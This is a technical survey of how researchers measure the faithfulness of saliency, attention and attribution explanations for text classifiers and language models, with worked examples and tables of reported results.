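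Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten share Jain and Wallace's doubts about attention as an explanation, but they criticise their experiments. Jain and Wallace, and Serrano and Smith, changed attention weights and watched the output. Grimsley and colleagues argue that these changes weren't surgical, because the attention layer depends on earlier layers and works together with them. They conclude that nobody can intervene on attention in the required way, so attention can't provide causal explanations. They advise researchers to look for non-causal explanations, such as the mathematical proof that no walk through Königsberg could cross each of its bridges exactly once.

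Neural networks are unusually easy to intervene on. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes them as closed, deterministic systems in which we know the causal links between all the components. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) treats the network of computations as a complete causal graph. In the film-review classifier, a researcher can compute the four hidden states, save them, swap two attention weights and run only the last layer. The earlier layers don't change, because nothing flows back to them from the attention weights. The weighted sum does change, but it lies on the path from the weights to the output, so holding it fixed would block the effect the researcher wants to measure.

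Researchers now make such interventions routinely. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, use Woodward's account to defend them. In one method, activation patching, a researcher runs a language model on "The capital of France is" and saves the activity of one component, such as an attention head. The researcher then runs the model on the same sentence about Germany and inserts the saved activity. If the answer changes from Berlin to Paris, that component carries information that helps cause the answer. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace how interventions on attention heads became a key way to establish causal relationships in transformers.

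Grimsley and colleagues were still right that attention weights alone don't give a causal explanation, but not because intervention is impossible. Attention weights must sum to 1, so a researcher can't raise one without lowering others or moving the total outside the range the model was trained on. Even a successful intervention shows the effect of a weight on a hidden state, not the effect of the word shown with that weight in a heat map. Millière and Buckner themselves say that attention patterns alone can't support strong conclusions about how information flows through a network, partly because researchers can switch off many heads with little effect.

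Their standard favours occlusion. Input words have no earlier causes inside the model that need to be held fixed, and Stanford AI Lab counts deleting an input feature as an intervention. Deletion identifies causes of the model's output, which aren't necessarily related to the target it predicts. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises gradients, relevance propagation, integrated gradients and Shapley values because they give importance to variables with no statistical link to that target. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus noise, a second records only the noise, and the model subtracts the second reading from the first. The second reading is unrelated to the signal, but the model uses it to cancel the noise. A high score for that reading would mislead a scientist looking for signs of a disease, but it would give a developer correct information about the model.

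### Other users and other goals

Bastings and Filippova limit their conclusion to the goal and user they started from. They consider attention's role inside a model a good subject for research, and cite studies that found distinct functions for some heads of a transformer. In another study, researchers trained heads to mark the grammatical relations between words. Such work treats attention as part of the mechanism, so it doesn't require the largest weight to fall on the most important word.

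They also allow that attention may be a useful explanation for other users with other goals. Their example is a 2019 experiment in which researchers trained a model's attention to match the words people had marked as reasons. People who saw this attention finished a task faster than people who saw random attention or attention from a model without that training. Bibal and colleagues consider this kind of training promising for users who want explanations to be plausible as well as faithful, and report that it often improves the model's performance.

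Matching human highlights makes attention more plausible but not necessarily more faithful. Speed is also a doubtful measure of success when people use the highlights to check a model's answer, because students who saw marked facts in the *HoT* experiment were also faster but accepted more wrong answers. Trained attention is easier to defend when it is used to direct a reader to the relevant part of a long document, because the reader then judges the passage without relying on the model's reasons.

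## 2020 to 2025: measuring faithfulness by deleting words and by planting clues

A developer who accepts Bastings and Filippova's argument still has to choose a saliency method, and needs to know how faithful each one is. Researchers have since measured faithfulness mainly by deleting the highlighted words, or by training a model to rely on a word they chose and checking whether the heat map highlights it.

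### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, released seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label. They also proposed two measures that don't use these marks. If r is the rationale, the set of highlighted words, and m is the model's probability for the class it predicts from the full text x, then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

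sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness, because deleting its words removes the evidence the model used. It should have low sufficiency, because the model should make nearly the same prediction from those words alone. The table shows both measures for the review in which "awful" or "terrible" adds 0.90 to the score and "slow" adds 0.05.

| Rationale | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
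| --- | --- | --- |
| awful, terrible | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 |
| awful | 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 |
| slow | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 |
| awful, terrible, slow | 0.95 − 0 = 0.95 | 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 |

"Awful, terrible" scores better on both measures than "slow", the word with the highest leave-one-out score. "Awful" alone is as sufficient as the pair, and we can tell that the model had other evidence only because the word's comprehensiveness is 0. If the explanation may contain just one word, "slow" is more comprehensive but "awful" is more sufficient.

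Highlighting every word gets the best score on both, so a comparison is fair only between rationales of the same length. DeYoung and colleagues either take as many top-ranked words as people marked on average in that dataset, or average the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words. They used the averages to compare three ways of ranking words in a classifier that combines BERT with an LSTM:

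| Ranking | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Film reviews: sufficiency | Sentence pairs: comprehensiveness | Sentence pairs: sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On the film reviews, attention agreed best with the human marks but scored lowest of the three methods on comprehensiveness. On the sentence pairs, its top words scored worse on sufficiency than random words. DeYoung and colleagues considered the best way to measure faithfulness an open question, but their measures became standard. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) still uses both measures for language models.

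LIME does well partly because it fits its scores to the model's outputs for texts with words removed, and the test also removes words. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, object that such a test mostly measures how closely an explanation method resembles the test. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar problem with checking whether the scores add up to a difference in outputs, since methods designed to have this property pass automatically.

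Another approach is to search directly for the words that score best, without using an explanation method. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) typically allowed each method 1,000 passes through the model per text. Trying random sets of words and keeping the best one beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. The winning sets do have the measured effect on the output, but it is less certain whether that effect reveals anything about how the model reads ordinary text.

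### Texts unlike the training data

Bastings and Filippova noted that deleting words may produce a text unlike anything in the training data, which researchers call an out-of-distribution input. The output may then change because the text is strange rather than because the evidence is gone.

Hase and colleagues illustrate the problem with a BERT classifier that learned the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Hiding the only word in an input leaves a hidden-word symbol, and this symbol did not appear in that training data. Suppose two copies of the classifier, trained from different random starting values, both give "awful" a 0.98 probability of being negative. For the hidden-word symbol, one copy gives 0.90 and the other 0.20. The comprehensiveness of "awful" is then 0.08 for the first copy and 0.78 for the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

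They don't dispute that hiding the word changed the given model's output. Their objection builds on Jacovi and Goldberg's idea of alignment with readers' expectations. People expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, but this score depends heavily on the random starting values.

How unusual the altered texts are depends on the model and on what replaces the words. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) tested this with news articles and two versions of Google's Gemma. It counted an altered article as unfamiliar if it was less probable than 99 per cent of the originals. For the version trained to follow instructions, replacing the important words with a symbol for an unknown word made 98 to 99.9 per cent of the articles unfamiliar, while deleting them made 12 to 60 per cent unfamiliar. When another language model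 filled the gaps with fitting words, the share was only 4.5 to 6.4 per cent. For the version fine-tuned as a classifier, no method of removing words made much more than 5 per cent of the articles unfamiliar.

Replacement words that fit the sentence solve one problem but introduce another, because they have their own meanings. Replacing "good" with "decent" tests the difference between those two words rather than the effect of removing "good".

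### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, retrain the network so that the altered test images resemble its training data. They rank the pixels of every training and test image with the method being assessed and replace the highest-ranked share with an average colour. They then train a new network on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall faster than when they remove random pixels.

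Their network recognised objects in photographs with 76.68 per cent accuracy. When they blanked out a random 90 per cent of the pixels, accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information was still there, so the drop without retraining is poor evidence of how important the missing pixels were. With retraining, gradients and integrated gradients identified important pixels no better than random rankings did.

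However, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, the retrained network isn't the one that produced the heat maps. This difference matters in their own experiment with artificial data. Each example has 16 features. All of them contain strong shared noise, and four also contain a weak signal that determines the label. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and deleted the 12 features without a signal. Accuracy fell quickly, but they treat this drop as a misleading result that retraining removes.

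But a linear model fitted to such data will generally use those 12 features to estimate the noise and subtract it, like the second sensor in the previous section's example, so the original model did depend on them. A retrained model can cancel the noise with the remaining four features and stay accurate. The retraining test therefore shows which features contain information that a model of this type needs, but not necessarily which ones the original model used.

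Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted the test to text and tackled repetition. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a heat map may correctly highlight "great", but a retrained classifier can manage with "liked". They therefore hide a tenth of the words, retrain, compute new importance scores with the new model, and hide the next tenth. "Liked" should then come up in a later round. They summarise the result as

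score = (area between the random curve and the method's curve) / (area between the random curve and the accuracy with every word hidden)

Suppose accuracy is 0.90 on full texts and 0.50 with everything hidden. With half the words hidden, it is 0.80 for random words and 0.65 for the method's top words. If straight lines join these points and the share of hidden words runs from 0 to 1, the areas are 0.075 and 0.25, so the score is 30 per cent. A score of zero or below means that the method was no better than chance. Some of the results, in per cent, were:

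| Dataset and model | Attention | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB, LSTM | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | – | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| SNLI, LSTM | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| SNLI, RoBERTa | – | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| Diabetes, LSTM | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |

RoBERTa is a transformer similar to BERT, so it has no single attention weight per word. For the LSTM, attention was among the best methods on seven of eight datasets. This is better than one would expect from Bastings and Filippova's argument, but the test measures whether the highlighted words are useful for the task. Wiegreffe and Pinter had already found that an LSTM's attention weights help a simpler model.

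The procedure can also reveal labels by accident. If "bad" counts as evidence for "negative", the test hides it in negative reviews but may leave it in positive ones, for example in the phrase "not bad". The retrained model can then learn that a visible "bad" means a positive review. According to Madsen and colleagues, this leak can make a method look less faithful than it is, but not more faithful.

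Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that a method's retraining score can improve even when its explanations don't. They blurred finished heat maps of images, without using the network or the image. Blurring can't add information about the network, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Compact patches seem to score better. Removing one random rectangle that covered 90 per cent of the image reduced retrained accuracy on one dataset to 5 per cent, while removing the same number of scattered pixels left it at 62 per cent. The study didn't test text, but methods that highlight whole phrases might gain a similar advantage.

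### Training on shortened texts from the start

No second model is needed if the original training includes shortened texts. For every training text, Hase and colleagues add a copy that keeps the original label but only 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the words, chosen at random. The model then learns which label is likely given the remaining words, so its output on a text with hidden words has a definite meaning.

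This training lowered accuracy on full texts by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets and raised accuracy on shortened texts by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly eliminated the differences between ways of removing a word. In ordinary models, setting embeddings to zero, as in the occlusion method that Bastings and Filippova describe, lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the symbol for a hidden word.

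Training on shortened texts also changed the faithfulness scores. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the best word sets from the random search had a comprehensiveness of 0.56 in ordinary models and 0.32 in models trained on shortened texts. Hase and colleagues conclude that high scores are easier to obtain when the inputs are unfamiliar. The choice of training can also change which explanation method scores better. On SNLI, Anchors had a sufficiency of 0.12 and LIME 0.20 in ordinary models, where lower is better, but in models trained on shortened texts Anchors had 0.31 and LIME 0.27.

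Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, train the model with anything from none to all of the words hidden in half of the examples. They also test statistically whether masked texts are familiar to the model, instead of assuming it, by comparing its internal vectors for masked test texts with those for masked validation texts. Across 16 datasets, they found that methods that score words by hiding them were generally more faithful than gradient methods. This result again favours methods that resemble the test, but they had a reason to expect it, because their training removes a known source of error from those methods.

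In their 2026 paper on Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues define faithfulness to require that importance scores predict the effects of a stated set of changes to the input within a stated tolerance. The definition also requires the changes to be of a kind the model encountered in training. Neither approach helps a user who has to explain an existing model trained only on full texts. Hase and colleagues also can't guarantee that their training removes all influence of the random starting values.

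### Planting a clue

Deletion tests compare explanations without knowing the correct one. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, create cases where they know which words matter. Filippova was among them, and they again had a developer in mind, one who wants to find shortcuts, simple rules that a model has picked up from its training data. Earlier studies had found that BERT classifiers largely ignore the text of an IMDB review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". The protocol has six steps:

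1. Choose the type of shortcut that the explanation method should reveal.
2. Copy texts from a real dataset, insert clue tokens at random positions and let the clue determine the label. Add these texts to the original data, and make a separate test set in which every text contains the clue.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Check that the model trained on the mixed data uses the clue.
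5. Rank the tokens of each test text with every explanation method.
6. Measure how often the clue tokens come out on top.

The clues are tokens that don't occur in the original data, such as "#0" and "#1". In the single-token shortcut, "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1. In the token-in-context shortcut, these tokens determine the label only if another special token is present. In the ordered-pair shortcut, both tokens occur and the first one gives the label. For the shortcuts with two tokens, Bastings and colleagues also put one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that it isn't informative alone.

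Step 4 has two checks. The models trained on mixed data got at least 99.7 per cent of the clue texts right, so they had learned the shortcut. The models trained on the original data got 50 per cent, which is chance, so the ordinary words in those texts don't indicate the label. Together, these results make it very likely that the clue caused the mixed-data models' predictions.

Neither check rules out that a model ignores the extra token in the token-in-context shortcut. Every text in the clue test set contains that token, so a model that relied only on "#0" or "#1" would also score 100 per cent. The ordinary texts with a single clue token discourage this in training.

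Bastings and colleagues score only the top of each ranking, which is the part that an arg-max explanation uses:

precision at k = (number of clue tokens among the k highest-ranked tokens) / k

Here k is the number of clue tokens, 1 or 2, and the result is an average over all test texts. If the two highest-ranked tokens are "#0" and "film" and the clue tokens are "#0" and "#1", the precision is 0.5. The tests covered four families of methods on two collections of film reviews and one of abusive comments. The table gives the lowest and highest precision over the three datasets, for one version of each method.

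| Method and model | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient length, BERT | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Gradient length, LSTM | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| Gradient × input, BERT | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| Gradient × input, LSTM | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, BERT | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
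| Integrated gradients, LSTM | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.80–0.95 |
| LIME, BERT | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| LIME, LSTM | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |

The length of the gradient had a precision of 0.99 or more in seven of the nine BERT tests, but only about 0.5 in six of the nine LSTM tests. It was the best method for BERT, even though it measures sensitivity rather than saliency by Bastings and Filippova's distinction. Gradient times input found the single token every time in the LSTM, but its precision for BERT was as low as 0.29.

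A precision of 0.5 with two clue tokens usually means that the method ranks one of them at the top and misses the other. The gradient length probably missed a token that the LSTM did use, because integrated gradients found both tokens in the same kind of model with a precision of up to 0.95.

Small choices within a method mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging a token's slopes, instead of taking the length of the vector they form, reduced the precision for BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46, presumably because positive and negative slopes cancel out. For integrated gradients on single tokens in short film reviews, replacing the all-zero baseline with the mask token, which stands for a hidden word, raised BERT's result from 0.29 to 0.71. The claim that gradients are faithful is therefore too vague to test unless it specifies these choices. These figures come from one training run per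 model, and the models are now old, but anyone can repeat the protocol with newer ones.

### Data with nothing to find

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained classifiers on sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so no token or position was a clue to the label. They recorded which token each explanation method ranked first. An unbiased method should rank each position first about equally often.

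They used three artificial datasets, each with 8,000 training and 1,000 test sequences. One mixed "table", "the" and full stops, another mixed full stops and commas, and the third arranged different punctuation marks in random order. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 version, ten times each and applied six explanation methods. As expected, the classifiers performed at chance level. The table shows how far the positions of the top tokens were from an even spread, using the Jensen–Shannon distance (0 to 1).

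| Data | Gradient, BERT | Gradient, ModernBERT | Integrated gradients, BERT | Integrated gradients, ModernBERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "table", "the" and full stops | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Full stops and commas | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Different punctuation marks | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.04 |

In ModernBERT, plain gradients strongly favoured the start of the sequences of full stops and commas. Integrated gradients were more even across positions but favoured full stops over commas. Across all six methods, ModernBERT's position bias was equal to or weaker than BERT's, but its bias towards particular tokens was stronger, with an average distance for the punctuation marks of 0.29, compared with 0.19 for BERT.

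The source of these preferences is less clear. Even a classifier trained on random labels may depend slightly more on the first token, in which case a method that highlights that token would be right about the model. But Kamp and colleagues point out that different methods gave different results for the same models, so the model can't be the only source. They also found that the method that differed most from the others was usually the one furthest from an even spread. That makes an outlier suspicious, but methods can also differ because they measure different things.

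Comprehensiveness and sufficiency didn't detect any of this. On the punctuation marks, both were between −0.07 and 0.01 for every method, and they were 0.00 for plain gradients, which had the strongest preferences in BERT. The model's output hardly depends on any token, so deleting one changes almost nothing. Here a sufficiency of 0, which would normally count as excellent, shows only that the model had learned nothing useful. Kamp and colleagues suggest using the two measures to check for that.

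They then turned to a task that the models could learn, with F1 scores above 0.98. Each text had three sentences, either all or none of which described a cause and effect, and every trio appeared in all six orders. If position doesn't matter, the top word should fall in the first, middle and last sentence equally often. With BERT, it fell slightly more often in the last, especially in texts without causes. For ModernBERT, the distance from an even spread was between 0.01 and 0.11. This distance can't get as large with three sentences as with 20 tokens, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but position preferences seem to be a smaller problem when a text contains strong evidence.

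### From planted clues to ordinary reasoning

A method can pass the shortcut test and still fail on ordinary texts. Madsen and colleagues considered this test the most valid of the earlier ones they reviewed, but objected in 2021 that a model may behave very differently when a text contains a planted clue. The clue "#0" settles the label, whereas an ordinary review contains many weak hints, some of which count against the label or change each other's meaning.

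The protocol's results support this caution. For the LSTM on IMDB, the precision of gradient times input fell from 1.00 to 0.35 when the clue token needed a second token to take effect. A method that does well on one planted clue can do much worse on a slightly more complex one, so we can't assume it will do well on irony or negation.

Redundant clues make some other methods less precise. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) planted rules in six models, including rules that any one of several words, such as "awful" or "terrible", could trigger. On these rules, leave-one-out scores had a precision of only 0.64 to 0.66, and LIME's fell to 0.49 in one case. Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and a variant of it stayed between 0.97 and 0.99.

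*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) inserted a shortcut into some film reviews but also computed scores for reviews without it, which show what a method may find in practice. In one that ends "Rating: 4/10", the top token was "10", with a score of 0.869. This fits the earlier finding that classifiers rely on ratings, and a developer could check whether this one does by changing the 4 to a 9. But the highlighted "10" appears in the ratings of both good and bad reviews.

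Heat maps have a similar limitation with the ordered-pair shortcut, even when a method scores 1.00. The order of "#0" and "#1" determines the label, but a perfect heat map highlights the same two tokens in either order. It satisfies the first half of Bastings and Filippova's definition by identifying the most important tokens, but it doesn't summarise the reasoning because it doesn't show that their order matters.

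Failing this test is more informative than passing it, so the test is useful for ruling methods out. If a method often misses the one token that determines the label, a developer has little reason to trust that version of the method on the same kind of model when the evidence is weaker. A developer can make the test more relevant by planting a clue that resembles the suspected fault, such as a two-part rating.

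These results make Jacovi and Goldberg's degrees of faithfulness somewhat more concrete, and they confirm that the degree depends on the model and the task. Methods with similar scores can still differ in an important way. For ordered pairs in the abusive comments, ranking tokens by the length of the LSTM's gradient had a precision of 0.56, and ranking them by the gradient's average had 0.60. But to find both clue tokens, a reader would have to go down to the 13th token on average in the ranking by length, and to the 21st in the other.

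How faithful an explanation has to be depends on its use. The gradient length's lowest precision for BERT was 0.87, so about one in eight highlighted tokens was not part of the clue. A developer who looks through fifty heat maps for a recurring pattern can tolerate that error rate, but the judge in Jacovi and Goldberg's example sees only one heat map and has no others to compare it with.

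## 2025 to 2026: important inputs in models that generate text

A heat map for a classifier explains one output, such as the label given to a review. A language model may answer a question with hundreds of tokens, each with its own probability and most important inputs. Each token also becomes an input for the tokens after it, so the reason for a late sentence may be an earlier sentence in the same answer.

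Someone therefore has to choose which stretch of the answer to explain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the chosen stretch Y and everything before it X, including any earlier sentences of the answer. The log-probability of the stretch is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

log P(Y | X) = log P(y₁ | X) + log P(y₂ | X, y₁) + …

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses this sum as the output to explain when the target is longer than one token. The most important input can change depending on which part of the output is explained. Suppose a model reads a match report and a question, and answers "Neil Rackers' shortest field goal in the game was 21 yards." Removing the report's sentence about field goals lowers the probability of "21" from 0.9 to 0.3, a fall of 1.1 in log-probability. Removing the question lowers the probability of ten other tokens from 0.9 to 0.7 each,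 a total fall of 2.5. The question is therefore the most important input for the whole answer, but the report's sentence is the most important for "21", the only token a reader would want to check.

The inputs can also be tokens, sentences, documents or turns of a conversation. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, prefer sentences because a word is ambiguous without the sentence around it. Scoring a whole sentence also keeps "not" and "good" together, but it doesn't show which words mattered. Their method trains a separate network on the prompts and answers of a model that users can reach only through a company's interface. They describe the resulting scores as observational rather than causal.

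### An answer in two steps

A model might answer the prompt "Tom has 3 boxes. Each box holds 4 pens. He gives away 5 pens. How many are left?" with "Tom has 12 pens. After giving away 5, he has 7." If we delete "Tom has 3 boxes" from the prompt but keep "Tom has 12 pens" in the answer, the model can still subtract 5 from 12, so the last sentence stays about as probable as before. If we delete the same sentence and let the model rewrite the whole answer, it can't get to 12. The leave-one-out score of the prompt's first sentence is close to zero in the first case and large in the second.

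Cohen-Wang and colleagues keep the earlier text in place, so they measure direct influence. One method in *Thought Anchors* (2025) lets the later text change. It compares the final answers in 100 continuations that follow either a given reasoning sentence or one with a different meaning. The most influential sentences were typically ones where the model made a plan or went back on an earlier step.

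Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, compute indirect influence from direct scores. An existing method, such as integrated gradients, scores the influence of all earlier sentences on each generated sentence. Walker and Ewetz set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest so that they sum to 1 for each generated sentence. For the pens, leaving the question itself aside, the weights might be:

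| Generated sentence | 3 boxes | 4 pens in each | gives away 5 | "Tom has 12 pens" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tom has 12 pens. | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | – |
| After giving away 5, he has 7. | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

To explain the last sentence, they multiply the weights along each path back to the prompt and add up the paths. "Tom has 3 boxes" gets 0.05 directly and 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 through the intermediate step, a total of 0.35. "Each box holds 4 pens" also gets 0.35, and "He gives away 5 pens" gets 0.30. The direct method would discard the 0.60 and rank the sentence about giving pens away far above the other two. If the matrix A holds all the weights, the total influence is

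A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and each power adds the paths that are one step longer. The series ends because a sentence can influence only later ones.

*Tracing the Evidence* (2026), on models that reason about images, also adds up paths but scores the intermediate steps too. It multiplies a token's outgoing influence by 1 plus its incoming influence. With the weights above and no discount for longer paths, "Tom has 12 pens" would score (1 + 1) × 0.60 = 1.20 and "Tom has 3 boxes" would score 0.35. The most important input is then a sentence the model wrote, which helps someone checking the arithmetic but not someone asking which facts in the prompt mattered.

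### Do the graphs pass deletion tests?

Walker and Ewetz deleted prompt sentences one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how quickly the original output became less probable. They used two versions of this test, five underlying attribution methods, two models (Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B) and two datasets. One dataset has questions that need several steps, and the other has tasks in which the model must repeat some of the facts in its prompt. The graph did better than the direct method in all 40 comparisons, by 11 per cent on average and 30 per cent at most. On maths problems, with four models, it also did better in all 40 comparisons, by 16 per cent on average.

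The same examples recur across methods and tests, so the wins aren't 40 independent confirmations. Some of the wins are also tiny, such as an improvement from 0.185 to 0.184 on a score where lower is better. The underlying method can also matter more than the graph. On the multi-step questions with Llama, a direct method based on deletion scored 0.332, while the graph built from integrated gradients scored 0.412.

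For the maths problems, Walker and Ewetz also checked whether the explanation covered every sentence needed for the answer. A sentence counts as covered if it receives between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. The graph covers all three sentences about Tom's pens, while the direct method covers none. Overall, the graph did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. This check measures what a correct solution requires. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against this, because a model may reach the right answer without using every sentence.

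Setting negative scores to zero prevents the graph from representing a sentence that counts against the answer. Walker and Ewetz report that keeping the negative scores made the explanations considerably less faithful. They present the graph as a simplified picture of how influence spreads, not as a description of the model's internal computation.

In long conversations, an explanation that stops at the nearest relevant text may be useless. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, give the example of an airline's assistant that promises a customer a full refund from travel insurance. The direct method gives the highest rank to the confirmation of the cancelled booking, which does not mention insurance. Tang and colleagues apply attribution again to each of the assistant's earlier turns, until they reach the health reason the customer gave and the records the assistant looked up. Across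 four models, this raised the share of original sources found from 11–38 per cent to 82–94 per cent.

Language models produced the reference answers for this test, and people checked only some of them. Tang and colleagues also had one model trace conversations that another had written. Their results therefore show where the information in a transcript came from, but not that the assistant relied on it.

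### When the answer comes from memory

Because the attribution graph rescales the weights for each generated sentence to sum to 1, it also eventually assigns all the credit to the prompt, even for a fact that came from the model's training.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often a model answers from memory when it is supposed to answer from retrieved passages and cite them. They changed a fact in all the passages, such as a date, and asked the question again. If the model still gave the original date, it had answered from memory. Depending on the model, 1.2 to 15.7 per cent of the testable claims came from memory. The rate also depended on the size of the change. For one model, it was 4.6 per cent when they moved dates by two to five years and 16.3 per cent when they moved them by more than a century. In the four larger models, 89 to 100 per cent of the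 claims from memory carried a citation.

Deleting passages was a poor way to tell which claims came from the model's memory. Leave-one-out scores correctly ranked a claim from memory against one from the passages 54 to 67 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. One likely reason is redundancy, as with "awful" and "terrible". A date in a passage may also be in the model's memory, so deleting the passage changes little. Comparing the model's probabilities with and without the passages worked better, averaging 79 per cent for the disputed token but only about 70 per cent for the whole sentence. According to Abbas and colleagues, even the 79 per cent figure reflects what information the model had rather than what it used.

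### Keeping the amount of text equal

Deletion tests can also favour an explanation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Some newer versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency keep each word with a probability equal to its importance score, instead of deleting a fixed number of top words. Huang and Chan (2026) show in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that these versions keep more text for methods that give higher importance scores on average.

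If one method scores four words 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.81, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01, the rankings are the same. But the test keeps an average of 1.6 words for the first method and 1.02 for the second, which are the sums of their scores. On film reviews, the test kept 80 words for random scores, and sufficiency was 0.132 (higher is better in this version). For each of four gradient-based methods, it kept about 20 words, and sufficiency was below 0.09.

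Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of words. In the example, squaring the first method's scores gives exactly the second's, so the two methods now get the same result. They repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and combine the results.

After the correction, all eight methods Huang and Chan tested beat random scores for sufficiency on average, but none was clearly best. For comprehensiveness, two or three of the eight did worse than random scores in each of the two models. Attention, for example, averaged 0.768 in one model, compared with 0.779 for random scores. Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention, had the best average in both models. They say it suits a test of the full set of scores better than a test of the few highest-ranked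 words, so its success is limited evidence for an arg-max explanation. The test still blanks out words, so the altered inputs may be unlike ordinary text.

### Shifting attention to other words

The 2019 experiments changed attention in the last step of small classifiers. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed it in every layer of four small language models. Earlier work had suggested that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help a model carry context forward. Dangal and Shakya added a constant to the raw attention scores of these tokens, which raised the attention on them by 16 and 24 per cent in the two models for which they give figures.

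Predictions mostly didn't improve. GPT-2 and the smaller of two Llama models showed no significant gain. A third model, OPT, did up to 2.8 percentage points better over short distances and up to 1.5 points worse over long ones, with a net effect near zero. The larger Llama seemed to get worse, but that result comes from only two runs. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens matter because of what their hidden states contain rather than how much attention they receive.

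They confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, although the lack of improvement matters most at 40 to 90 tokens. They also claim that the rate at which attention falls with distance doesn't predict how well a model retrieves a fact, which conflicts with their own figures. At 80 tokens, attention had fallen by 92 per cent in GPT-2, 90 per cent in the smaller Llama and 82 per cent in OPT, and the models ranked the right name above its three rivals in 10, 58.5 and 84 per cent of trials respectively. The models whose attention fell less did better, as one would expect if attention did matter, though three models of different kinds are too few to be sure.

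The experiment also raised attention in all heads at once. It is good evidence against using average attention to measure influence, but it does not show whether the weights of particular heads are informative.

### Learning which attention heads to trust

Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, AT2, depends on that possibility. It gives source i the score

τᵢ = Σ θₕ · aₕᵢ

where aₕᵢ is the attention that head h pays to the source while the model writes the target, and θₕ is a learned coefficient. Suppose one head gives 0.5 to "21" and 0.1 to a full stop, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The averages are 0.3 and 0.5, so the full stop ranks first. With coefficients of 1 and 0.1, the scores are 0.51 and 0.19, and "21" ranks first.

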